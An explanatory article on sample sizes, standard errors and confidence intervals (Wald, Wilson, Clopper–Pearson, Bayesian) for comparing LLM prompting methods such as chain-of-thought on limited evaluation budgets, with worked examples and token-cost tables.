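# Sample sizes and confidence bounds when prompting methods are compared on a small budget

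## What does an accuracy score on a sample of items measure?

A large language model is a program that responds to text with text. The text a user gives it is the prompt, and a prompting method is a general way of writing prompts for a type of task. In answer-only prompting, the user tells the model to give only the final answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user tells it to reason step by step in writing before answering. To see which method works better, researchers run both on a benchmark, which is a published set of test questions, or items, with an answer key. A program marks each of the model's answers right or wrong, and the accuracy score is the share marked right.

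An accuracy score measures one configuration, which is a combination of model, prompting method (down to the wording) and decoding settings, which govern how the program picks each next token (word piece) and when it stops. The name of the method doesn't specify all of these. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) for the final answer alone. Even when the prompt forbade any working, the models wrote long answers about a third of the time. One Qwen model, told to leave out the working on a problem about dividing 10 by 2/3, included it anyway and wrote 84 tokens, compared with 218 in its chain-of-thought reply. The researchers also forced direct answers by writing the opening of the answer themselves and stopping the model at most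 16 tokens later. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought improved the score of a commercial model, Qwen4-Max, by 2.7 points over the requested direct answers and by 16.0 points over the forced ones. Either figure could be reported as the benefit of chain-of-thought over answer-only prompting.

Every score costs money because developers charge by the token. OpenAI lists its GPT-6 Astra model at $10 per million tokens of prompt and $50 per million tokens of output, so a method costs more if it makes the model write more. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that one small Qwen model averaged 8,728 tokens per answer with its reasoning mode on and 1,943 with it off, with accuracies of 77.1% and 53.0%. At Astra's output price, those answers would cost about 44 and 10 cents each. Running one configuration on all 5,000 items of MATH, a benchmark of competition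 problems, would then cost roughly $2,200 with reasoning on and $490 with it off, while running it on 100 items would cost $44 and $10. Suites of many benchmarks cost even more. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) cites a 2022 figure of $9,337 for running a single model on one such suite, HELM. A team comparing a dozen configurations will often score each on a uniform sample, a subset drawn so that every item has the same chance of selection.

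### The binomial model and the standard error

Let p be a configuration's accuracy on the full benchmark. Suppose we draw one item at random and set X = 1 if the configuration answers it correctly and X = 0 if it doesn't. The probability that X = 1 is p, however much the items differ in difficulty, because this probability averages over easy and hard items. So the mean of X is p, and since X² = X, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p).

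Now draw n items independently. The number of right answers, K, follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n items come out right. Variances of independent draws add, so K has variance np(1 − p). The score is K/n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and p that sampling causes:

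SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing this number beneath every score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the same formula but objects to the usual way of building intervals from it when samples are small.

Take two invented methods. Method A answers 78 of 100 items correctly and method B answers 70. Nobody knows p, so the evaluator puts the observed share in its place:

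- Method A: √(0.78 × 0.22 / 100) = 0.041, or 4.1 points
- Method B: √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points

The 8-point gap between the methods is less than twice either standard error. For a given number of items, the standard error is largest at p = 50%, where it is 5.0 points for 100 items. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

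So far p has been the accuracy on the whole benchmark, but many people who quote a score mean something wider. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a guide to the statistics of AI evaluation in *New Report* (2026), which separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Miller works with generalized accuracy. He treats the benchmark's questions as random draws from an unseen, infinite population, because an evaluator usually cares about the underlying skill rather than the particular questions.

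The standard error depends on which accuracy is being estimated. For benchmark accuracy, the plain formula gives too large a value because a sample without repeats already covers part of the benchmark. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shrinking benchmarks, gives the exact factor for n items out of N as √((N − n)/(n(N − 1))). Multiplying this by √(p(1 − p)) gives the standard error, which falls to zero when n reaches N. The results for the running example follow.

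| What the evaluator wants to know about | SE, method A | SE, method B |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark of 164 items (the size of HumanEval, a programming benchmark) | 2.6 points | 2.9 points |
| A benchmark of 1,000 items | 3.9 points | 4.3 points |
| A benchmark of 5,000 items (the size of MATH) | 4.1 points | 4.5 points |
| The wider population of questions | 4.1 points | 4.6 points |

For generalized accuracy the correction does not apply. An evaluator who scored all 164 items and found 78% right would have no sampling error left about the benchmark, and 3.2 points about the population behind it. (The correction assumes that each item has one settled result; a model that answers differently on a second run adds variation of its own.)

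Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives an extreme case in which a model always solves half the items and never solves the other half. Every run of the full benchmark gives exactly 50%, so accuracy on that benchmark has no uncertainty. Yet p(1 − p) is 1/4, its largest possible value, and all of that variance comes from which questions entered the benchmark. Real benchmarks can come fairly close to this. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, and on average about 80% of the problems gave the same result all five times. A binomial interval computed from a model's 495 pooled runs was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the 99 tested.

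Whether a study needs benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy depends on its claim. Benchmark accuracy is enough for claims about the benchmark itself, such as "Method A scores higher than method B on MATH" or a leaderboard entry. Ye adds audits of a fixed item bank, and comparisons of two models on the same problems if the conclusion is limited to those problems. "Step-by-step prompting helps with competition mathematics" also covers problems that nobody has written yet, as does any advice to use method A from now on. These claims need generalized accuracy, which has a larger error. According to NIST, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

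When 100 items are sampled from several thousand, the two standard errors are nearly equal, as the table shows, so an evaluator on a small budget can use the plain formula for either. A claim about the wider population still requires assuming that the benchmark resembles a random draw from it.

### Confidence intervals, p-values and power

An evaluator computes a confidence interval from the sample, using a rule designed to produce a range that contains the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. The ends of the range are the confidence bounds. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval actually contains the true value, and some rules for 95% intervals have coverage below 95%. The textbook rule for a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, which gives method A an interval from about 70% to 86%.

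The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is how often the rule for computing intervals produces one that contains the true accuracy. If 1,000 teams each drew their own 100 items and computed their own interval, around 950 of those intervals would contain the true accuracy, provided the rule works as intended. Method A's interval, 70% to 86%, is one of the thousand, and it either contains the true accuracy or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings, including the claim that the true accuracy has a 95% chance of lying within the computed interval. A probability for the accuracy itself requires a prior distribution, which states how plausible each accuracy was before the data came in, and the resulting interval is called a credible interval.

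Researchers misinterpret confidence intervals about as often as students do. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret such statistics. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire, so the 2% figure may be too low, but surveys with different questions found similar confusion.

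If an evaluator scores method A again on a fresh sample of the same size, the new score has about an 83% chance of falling inside the first 95% interval. The chance is below 95% because the new score has sampling error too.

Comparing A with B usually involves a significance test. The null hypothesis here is that the two methods have the same true accuracy. The p-value (unrelated to the accuracy p) is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were correct. Suppose, for simplicity, that A and B had answered two separate random samples of 100 items. Two equally accurate methods would show a gap of 8 points or more, in either direction, about 20% of the time, so the p-value for an 8-point gap is about 0.20.

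The significance level is a cut-off, usually 0.05, that the evaluator fixes before seeing the data. If the p-value is at or below it, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference significant. A p-value of 0.20 is above the cut-off, but it is not evidence that A and B are equally good. Greenland and colleagues stress that a large p-value means only that the data would not be unusual if the hypothesis were true. The same data would not be unusual either if A were really 15 points better. With separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +20 points, so it includes both zero and 15. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a two-sided test of this kind at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis exactly when the 95% interval excludes zero.

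Power, worked out before the study, is the probability that the test will detect a true difference of a given size. If the true accuracies were 78% and 70%, two separate samples of 100 items would produce a significant result only about one time in four.

### What uniform sampling guarantees

Uniform sampling makes the score unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn equals the benchmark accuracy. This requires no assumptions about the model or the difficulty of the items. Survey statisticians have used the same argument for decades. Kawano and colleagues and Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, apply it to benchmarks by treating them as finite populations.

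Kawano and colleagues also tested the effect of non-uniform sampling. From a dataset of conversations in which users had graded every reply, they sampled rejected replies at about twice the rate of the others, then computed averages as if the draw had been uniform. Larger samples did not reduce the bias, and the coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%. An evaluator who takes the first 100 items in a file, or the 100 shortest, risks the same kind of bias.

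An unbiased score can still have a large error. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026), the errors of random subsets averaged only −0.27 points. Ignoring the sign, the average error ranged from 4.00 points on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, to 7.78 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

The guarantee also doesn't extend beyond the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 most recent public problems on the site LeetCode (one dropped out later), and they call it an idealisation to treat these as a random draw from any larger population. The interval can also be too narrow when items share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examined GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each of a limited set of arithmetic problems. As the evaluated items came from fewer sources,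 the ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide while the true spread of the scores tripled, and coverage fell from 99% to 54%.

Random selection also cannot correct flaws in the items themselves. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores partly reflect questions and answers that models memorised in training. A uniform sample contains about the same proportion of memorised items as the full benchmark, so its score is inflated by about the same amount. These items would raise the scores of both methods A and B, and may distort the gap between the methods less than they distort either score, but the standard error does not measure that distortion.

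## How do evaluators decide how many items to score?

Evaluators who pay by the token usually begin with what they can afford. The number of calls to the model is

calls = items × tasks × configurations × runs

A task here is a benchmark, or a part of one, that receives its own score, and a run is one pass through the sampled items. (Some prompting methods call the model several times per item, which multiplies the total again.) Each call costs

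cost per call = prompt tokens × prompt price + output tokens × output price

Suppose a team wants to compare answer-only prompting with long step-by-step reasoning on eight tasks, using GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million prompt tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose also that each question takes 200 prompt tokens, a short answer takes 10 output tokens, and a long answer takes 8,728, the average given earlier for a small Qwen model with its reasoning mode on.

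| Method | Prompt | Output | Cost per answer | 100 items on each of 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.20 cents | 0.05 cents | 0.25 cents | $2 |
| Long reasoning | 0.20 cents | 43.64 cents | 43.84 cents | $351 |

An answer with reasoning costs about 175 times as much as an answer alone. With $500, the team can score both methods on 141 items per task, or on 47 if it runs each item three times. The answer-only method accounts for less than 1% of the bill, so the sample size depends almost entirely on how much the model writes when it reasons.

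The team can measure that on a few items before it commits the rest of the money. A small trial run is also the advice in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators. (NAAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union.)

### Round numbers and leftover items

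Evaluators can pick a round number of items that fits their budget. In *Can We Afford The Perfect Prompt?*, McDonald, Colosimo and colleagues (2024) introduced the Economical Prompting Index, which lowers a method's accuracy score according to the tokens it uses. They tested six prompting methods on ten models, using 200 items from each of three datasets and 228 from a fourth, the multiple-choice exam MMLU (4 from each of its 57 subjects). That makes 828 items for each pairing of method and model, and 49,680 results in all.

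Answers were short by current standards. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, chain-of-thought prompting averaged 257 tokens per item, including the prompt. Even if all of those were output tokens, 200 items would cost $2.57 at Astra's prices, compared with $88 for 200 of the long answers in the example above. Self-consistency, which collects several answers to the same question and keeps the most common one, averaged 773 tokens. The index counts prompt and output tokens equally. McDonald and colleagues remark that many services charge more for prompts, but Astra charges five times as much for output tokens, so a plain token count now understates the cost of methods that make the model write more.

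With 200 items, the standard error is at most 3.5 points, and a 95% interval extends at most about 7 points to each side of the score. The MMLU sample of 228 is about as precise overall, but it has 4 questions from each of the 57 subjects, regardless of the subject's size. Professional law, the largest subject, has 1,534 of the benchmark's 14,042 test questions, or 11%, but makes up under 2% of the sample. A plain average over the 228 items therefore estimates the average of the 57 subject accuracies, which can differ from accuracy on the whole benchmark. The sample also can't support claims about single subjects, since a score on 4 items can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

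The number of available items sometimes limits the sample before the budget does. An evaluator who tunes a prompt on some items can't use those items for a fair final score. NAAIMES recommends setting aside 2 to 5 items for first experiments, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final evaluation. On a task with 250 items, that leaves 50 to 75 for the final evaluation, and a 95% interval could extend 11 to 14 points on each side of the score. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set typically matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark and a prompt that needs little adjustment could reasonably reverse the proportions. Calls made during tuning also use up part of the budget.

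### The survey formula

An evaluator can also start from the precision wanted and work back to the number of items, as opinion pollsters do. The margin of error, e, is the distance from the score to either end of its confidence interval. With the textbook interval,

e = z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = z² · p(1 − p)/e²

Evaluators don't know p before the study, so they usually assume the worst case, 50%. For a margin of 5 points, n = 1.96² × 0.25/0.05² = 384.2, which rounds up to 385. The last column of the table shows the cost of each sample at 43.84 cents per item, the figure given above for a long answer.

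| Margin at 95% confidence | Items if p = 50% | Items if p = 80% | Cost of the p = 50% sample, one task and one configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 62 | $43 |
| 7 points | 196 | 126 | $86 |
| 5 points | 385 | 246 | $169 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 683 | $468 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 1,537 | $1,053 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 6,147 | $4,210 |

The popular sample sizes of 100 and 200 thus give margins of about 10 and 7 points. An evaluator who is confident that accuracy will be near 80% can score about a third fewer items, but if accuracy turns out to be 60%, those 246 items give a margin of 6.1 points instead of 5. The formula is also unreliable when accuracy is close to 0 or 100%, because the textbook interval it is based on is unreliable there.

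Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* to compare 14 prompting methods on ten software engineering tasks with four models. They could not afford to run the full datasets, so they drew a random sample from each with 95% confidence and a 5% margin. Three of the samples had 378 to 382 items, as expected from the formula with a small correction for dataset size. The other seven had 390 or 391, slightly more than the formula ever requires at that margin. The samples total 3,872 items, or about 217,000 results across all the methods and models.

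The 5-point margin applies to each method's score on a task. Santana Junior and colleagues wrote ten versions of the prompt for each method to reduce the influence of wording, and they divided the items among them, so each version was tested on only 38 to 40 items. A score for one version would have a margin of about 16 points. An evaluator who plans to report subgroup results has to apply the formula to the smallest subgroup that will get its own score.

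The formula also assumes right-or-wrong marking, but only three of the ten tasks used accuracy. For the rest, the researchers used F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases, or measures such as BLEU that compare the output with a reference text. Researchers usually compute these from the sample as a whole, so a calculation based on p(1 − p) doesn't give their margins of error.

### When the benchmark is small

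The survey formula treats the supply of items as unlimited. For benchmark accuracy, the correction for benchmark size from the previous section applies. Statisticians call it the finite population correction, and it multiplies the plain standard error by

√((N − n)/(N − 1))

Suppose methods A and B are each scored on 100 items from a benchmark of 250. The correction multiplies the standard error by √(150/249) = 0.776, which lowers it from 4.1 to 3.2 points for method A and from 4.6 to 3.6 points for method B. An evaluator would need 166 items from a very large benchmark to get the same precision. The correction does not apply to generalized accuracy, so the standard errors there stay at 4.1 and 4.6 points.

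The correction can be large in real studies. For one of their datasets, McDonald and colleagues sampled 200 of the 250 items in a task about ambiguous pronouns from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is 3.1 points for accuracy on all 250 items, but 6.9 points for accuracy on ambiguous pronouns in general.

To plan a sample with the correction, let n₀ be the result of the survey formula before rounding. The number of items needed is then

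n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N)

For a 5-point margin, n₀ is 384.2.

| Items in the benchmark | Items needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|
| 164 (HumanEval) | 116 |
| 250 | 152 |
| 1,000 | 278 |
| 5,000 (MATH) | 357 |
| 14,042 (MMLU) | 374 |
| Wider population | 385 |

MMLU is 14 times as large as a benchmark of 1,000 items but needs only about a third more items for the same margin.

Some evaluators care only about a fixed set of items. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) discusses language models that screen abstracts for systematic reviews, where researchers have a known set of papers to sort. Checking the model's decision on every abstract leaves no sampling error for that review. A confidence interval matters when they check a random subset and use the result to decide whether the model can screen the rest.

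The correction can mislead an evaluator who tests a standard error by drawing many subsets from one benchmark. If each subset covers much of the benchmark, the scores vary less than the plain formula predicts, even when that formula is right for the wider population. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* allows for this by using a factor that assumes an infinite pool when it widens its intervals for items that share a source, because the ordinary standard error also assumes an infinite pool.

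Evaluators who want a firmer guarantee can use a bound that does not depend on the model's accuracy. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) calculates that 5,000 uniformly chosen MMLU items give a 95% margin of 1.54 points around the full benchmark score for any model. That is 35.6% of the items, and the same share of the cost if every item costs the same. For the same sample at 50% accuracy, the survey formula with the finite population correction gives a narrower margin of 1.1 points.

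### Why the formula is too optimistic for comparisons

A margin of 5 points describes the error in one score. When an evaluator subtracts one score from another, both errors enter the result. If the two samples are independent, the variances add, and the margin on the difference is

√(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points

To reduce this to 5 points, the evaluator needs twice as many items for each method, 769 instead of 385.

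In the running example, A and B score 78% and 70%. If those scores came from two separate samples of 385 items, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 14 points, compared with −4 to 20 points for samples of 100. The margin is 6.2 points because both accuracies are above 50%. The larger samples would be enough to distinguish A from B, but not to tell whether A's advantage is trivial or large.

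Checking whether two scores' confidence intervals overlap, as many readers do, misses some significant differences. If each score has a 5-point margin, the intervals overlap until the scores are 10 points apart, but the difference is already significant at about 7 points.

These figures assume that each method is scored on a separate sample. Researchers who compare prompting methods often give every method the same items, as Santana Junior and colleagues did. The margin of error on the difference then depends on how often the methods fail on the same items. It is usually smaller than for separate samples, but the survey formula can't be used to calculate how much smaller, because it has no term for this overlap in failures.

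A study with a 5-point margin of error on the difference between two methods won't reliably detect a 5-point difference. If the true difference were exactly 5 points, the result would be significant only about half the time. An evaluator comparing methods should choose the smallest difference worth detecting, then calculate how many items are needed to detect it with adequate power.

### What researchers report and what official bodies recommend

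In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark, and found that only 16.0%, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They selected these papers from 46,114 at six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, using keywords, a language model and manual screening. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each benchmark worked.

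The 16% figure is for papers about new benchmarks, so the rate among studies of prompting methods could differ. The coding also involved judgement. The team reviewed 46 papers twice, and agreement across all the categorical questions averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Still, even a sizeable error in the 16% would leave most papers without an interval or a test. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark papers state the sample size, justify its power and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score.

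NIST took up the same point in January 2026, when it released a draft of voluntary guidance called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March. The guidance is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors for benchmark scores and keeping claims within the scope of the benchmark.

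NAAIMES builds on the NIST draft and deals more directly with sample size. It tells evaluators to balance the number of items and runs against the budget, and to use power analysis where possible. It sets no minimum number of items, and it leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026), the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. As noted earlier, a score from a different set of similar questions has only about an 83% chance of falling inside this interval, although the institute describes it as the range of scores to expect from such a set.

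The institute adds that a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better than the first, since the intervals overlap. The conclusion is sound, although overlap is a poor test. If the models were scored on separate samples, the interval for the 4-point difference would run from about −6 to 14 points, which includes zero.

Evaluators with small samples still have to choose a statistical method. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, criticises the NIST and Canadian guidance for requesting intervals without recommending methods for small samples. He ran simulations for samples under 100 and built the results into a free program, evalstats, which does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo says that his simulations only loosely informed this cut-off. Most comparisons need far more than 15 items, because at 50% accuracy the survey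 formula gives a margin of about 25 points for a sample of that size.

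## How uncertain is a single accuracy score?

Method B answered 70 of 100 items correctly, and the textbook interval for its true accuracy runs from 61.0% to 79.0%. Statistical software offers at least three alternatives: the Wilson interval, the Clopper–Pearson interval and a Bayesian interval. For method B, all four agree to within about a percentage point at each end. They differ much more when a score is close to 0 or 100%, or when the sample has only about 20 items.

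In the formulas below, k is the number of correct answers out of n items, p̂ is the score k/n, and z is again 1.96. All four methods assume the sampled items are independent, so none of them accounts for items that share a source.

### The Wald interval

Statisticians call the textbook interval the Wald interval, after the significance test from which it follows:

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

*Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) traces the 95% interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors back to Laplace in 1812. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so a score should land within 1.96 standard errors of the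 true accuracy about 95% of the time.

The formula approximates the binomial distribution with a normal one and estimates the standard error from the observed score. The second approximation is poor when the score is near 0% or 100%. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% and it happens to answer 98 of 100 items correctly. The standard error calculated from that score is too small, and the interval runs from 95.3% to 100.7%, which misses the true accuracy and includes impossible values.

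If the model answers every item correctly, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval has no width. Taken literally, a score of 20 out of 20 would prove that the model never makes a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues found such collapsed intervals in real results from two small benchmarks, a tool-use test with 20 items and a mathematics competition with 15. They also note that an interval extends past 0 or 100% when the share of right or wrong answers is below 1/(1 + n/z²). With either 20 or 100 items, this happens at 3 or fewer wrong answers.

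### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson proposed a remedy in 1927. For each possible true accuracy p₀, he calculated the standard error from p₀ itself and asked whether the observed score lay within 1.96 of those standard errors. The interval contains every p₀ that passes:

|p̂ − p₀| ≤ z · √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p₀, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

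(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

For 70 correct answers out of 100, the interval is (0.7192 ± 0.0918)/1.0384, or 60.4% to 78.1%. The lower end fits the definition because, if the true accuracy were 60.4%, the standard error would be 4.9 points, and 1.96 times that is 9.6 points, the distance from 60.4% to 70%.

The centre of the interval is 69.3%, slightly closer to 50% than the score is. It is the score the model would have if the sample contained 3.84 extra items (z²) and the model had answered half of them correctly. These extra items move the centre less as the sample grows. They also keep the interval from shrinking to zero width when the model answers every real item correctly or every one incorrectly.

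Agresti and Coull simplified this by adding two right answers and two wrong ones to the data, then calculating the Wald interval as usual. For method B, that means 72 of 104, and the interval is again 60.4% to 78.1%.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

The Wilson interval still relies on a normal approximation. Clopper and Pearson avoided that approximation in 1934 by using the binomial probabilities directly, so software often labels their interval "exact".

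Their method tests every possible accuracy twice. Suppose method B's true accuracy were 60%. The probability of 70 or more right answers out of 100 would then be 2.48%, just under 2.5%, so the first test rejects 60% as too low. At slightly higher accuracies the probability rises above 2.5% and the test no longer rejects. The second test works from the other side: it rejects an accuracy as too high if 70 or fewer right answers would have a probability below 2.5%. The interval contains the accuracies that neither test rejects. Its lower end L and upper end U are therefore the solutions of

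P(K ≥ k, if the accuracy is L) = 0.025

P(K ≤ k, if the accuracy is U) = 0.025

Each probability is a sum of binomial terms, and solving for L or U by hand would be tedious. The beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, provides a direct route. Imagine drawing n random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and marking an item right if its number is at most p. Each item is then right with probability p. At least k items are right exactly when the k-th smallest number is at most p, and the k-th smallest of n such numbers follows the distribution Beta(k, n − k + 1). The binomial tail probability is thus also a beta probability, and the ends of the interval are beta quantiles:

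L = the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

U = the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

When k is 0, L is 0, and when k is n, U is 1. For 70 correct answers out of 100, the two distributions are Beta(70, 31) and Beta(71, 30), and the interval is 60.0% to 78.8%. In a spreadsheet, `BETA.INV(0.025, 70, 31)` returns the lower end.

### A Bayesian interval

A Bayesian (credible) interval needs a prior distribution. The uniform prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After k right answers out of n, the updated distribution (the posterior) is

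Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

and the interval runs from its 2.5% quantile to its 97.5% quantile. For method B the posterior is Beta(71, 31), which gives 60.4% to 78.1%. Given the uniform prior, the evaluator may say that the true accuracy has a 95% chance of lying in this range.

The prior has the same effect as adding one right answer and one wrong answer to the results. Compared with the Clopper–Pearson interval, the Bayesian interval's lower end is calculated with one more right answer and its upper end with one more wrong answer. Both ends move inwards, so the Bayesian interval always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval. Bowyer and colleagues describe the prior as shrinking an interval that is too wide.

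A uniform prior is a convention; few evaluators think a current model is as likely to score 3% on grade-school arithmetic as 93%. Bowyer and colleagues use it so that the benchmark results alone determine the interval. They acknowledge that a more specific prior could narrow the interval but could also be wrong or hard to justify. With 100 items, the choice among vague priors has little effect on the interval.

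### Perfect scores and the rule of three

The table gives the 95% intervals from all four methods for method B's score and three extreme results.

| Right answers | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 61.0% to 79.0% | 60.4% to 78.1% | 60.0% to 78.8% | 60.4% to 78.1% |
| 1 of 100 | −0.95% to 2.95% | 0.18% to 5.45% | 0.03% to 5.45% | 0.24% to 5.39% |
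| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.70% | 0% to 3.62% | 0.03% to 3.59% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.2% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

A perfect score on 20 items is compatible with a model that gets one item in seven wrong. The Bayesian interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, so it excludes an accuracy of exactly 100% even though the model made no mistakes. An evaluator can avoid this by leaving out the whole 5% at the lower end, which gives an interval of 86.7% to 100%.

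For results with no mistakes, or no right answers, there is a quick approximation called the rule of three. If a model's true error rate is q, the probability of no errors in n items is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives approximately

q = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. An evaluator who sees no errors in 100 items can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 3% (2.95% without the approximation). For 20 items the rule gives 15%, and the exact figure is 13.9%. It also works in reverse: to show that an error rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 right answers and no wrong ones.

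The rule gives a one-sided bound, with the whole 5% risk at one end. The Clopper–Pearson interval in the table allows only 2.5% at each end, so its limit is higher. Agresti and Coull approximate that limit as 3.69/n.

### How often the intervals contain the true accuracy

With 100 items there are only 101 possible scores, each with its own interval. An evaluator can therefore calculate the coverage exactly for any true accuracy by adding up the probabilities of the scores whose intervals contain that accuracy. The next table shows the coverage for 100 items. Coverage is the same for accuracies equally far from 50%, such as 5% and 95%.

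| True accuracy | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 70% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| 90% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| 95% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| 99% | 63% | 92% | 98% |

For accuracies between 50% and 90%, the Wald interval does about as well as the Wilson interval, but the Wald interval's coverage falls sharply near 100%. If a model's true accuracy is 99%, it answers every item correctly in 37% of 100-item samples. Each time, the Wald interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, which excludes the true accuracy.

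Coverage also jumps between neighbouring accuracies. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that the Wald interval with 100 items has 95.2% coverage at a true accuracy of 10.6% but 91.1% at 10.7%. Coverage drops because the interval for 6 right answers ends at 10.65%, so it contains the first accuracy but not the second. A score of 6 comes up about 4% of the time at these accuracies.

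Larger samples don't reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage either. At a true accuracy of 50%, the interval contains the true value 95.1% of the time with 17 items but only 91.9% with 40. Many textbooks allow the interval if the expected numbers of right and wrong answers are both at least 5 or 10. With 40 items at 50%, both are 20, so the rule allows the interval despite its low coverage. Brown and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the Wald interval. For up to 40 items, they recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval whose prior gives extra weight to accuracies near 0 and 100%. Above 40 items, they find these two and Agresti and Coull's shortcut about equally good, and recommend the shortcut because it is simplest.

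### Simulations of language model evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated benchmark results. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 100%. For each accuracy, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They computed intervals for every dataset at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The results hardly changed when they repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

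With 100 items, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Agresti and Coull had calculated almost the same average, 92.2%, without simulation. The shortfall was larger with fewer items. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% coverage at every sample size.

The 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, and the exact figures above show that the misses come mostly from models that get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. An evaluator whose methods score 70% and 78% on 100 items therefore loses very little by using the Wald interval. The Bayesian interval was bound to do well on average because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes as its prior. In further tests with models that were mostly good or mostly bad, though, it generally did no worse than the Wald interval.

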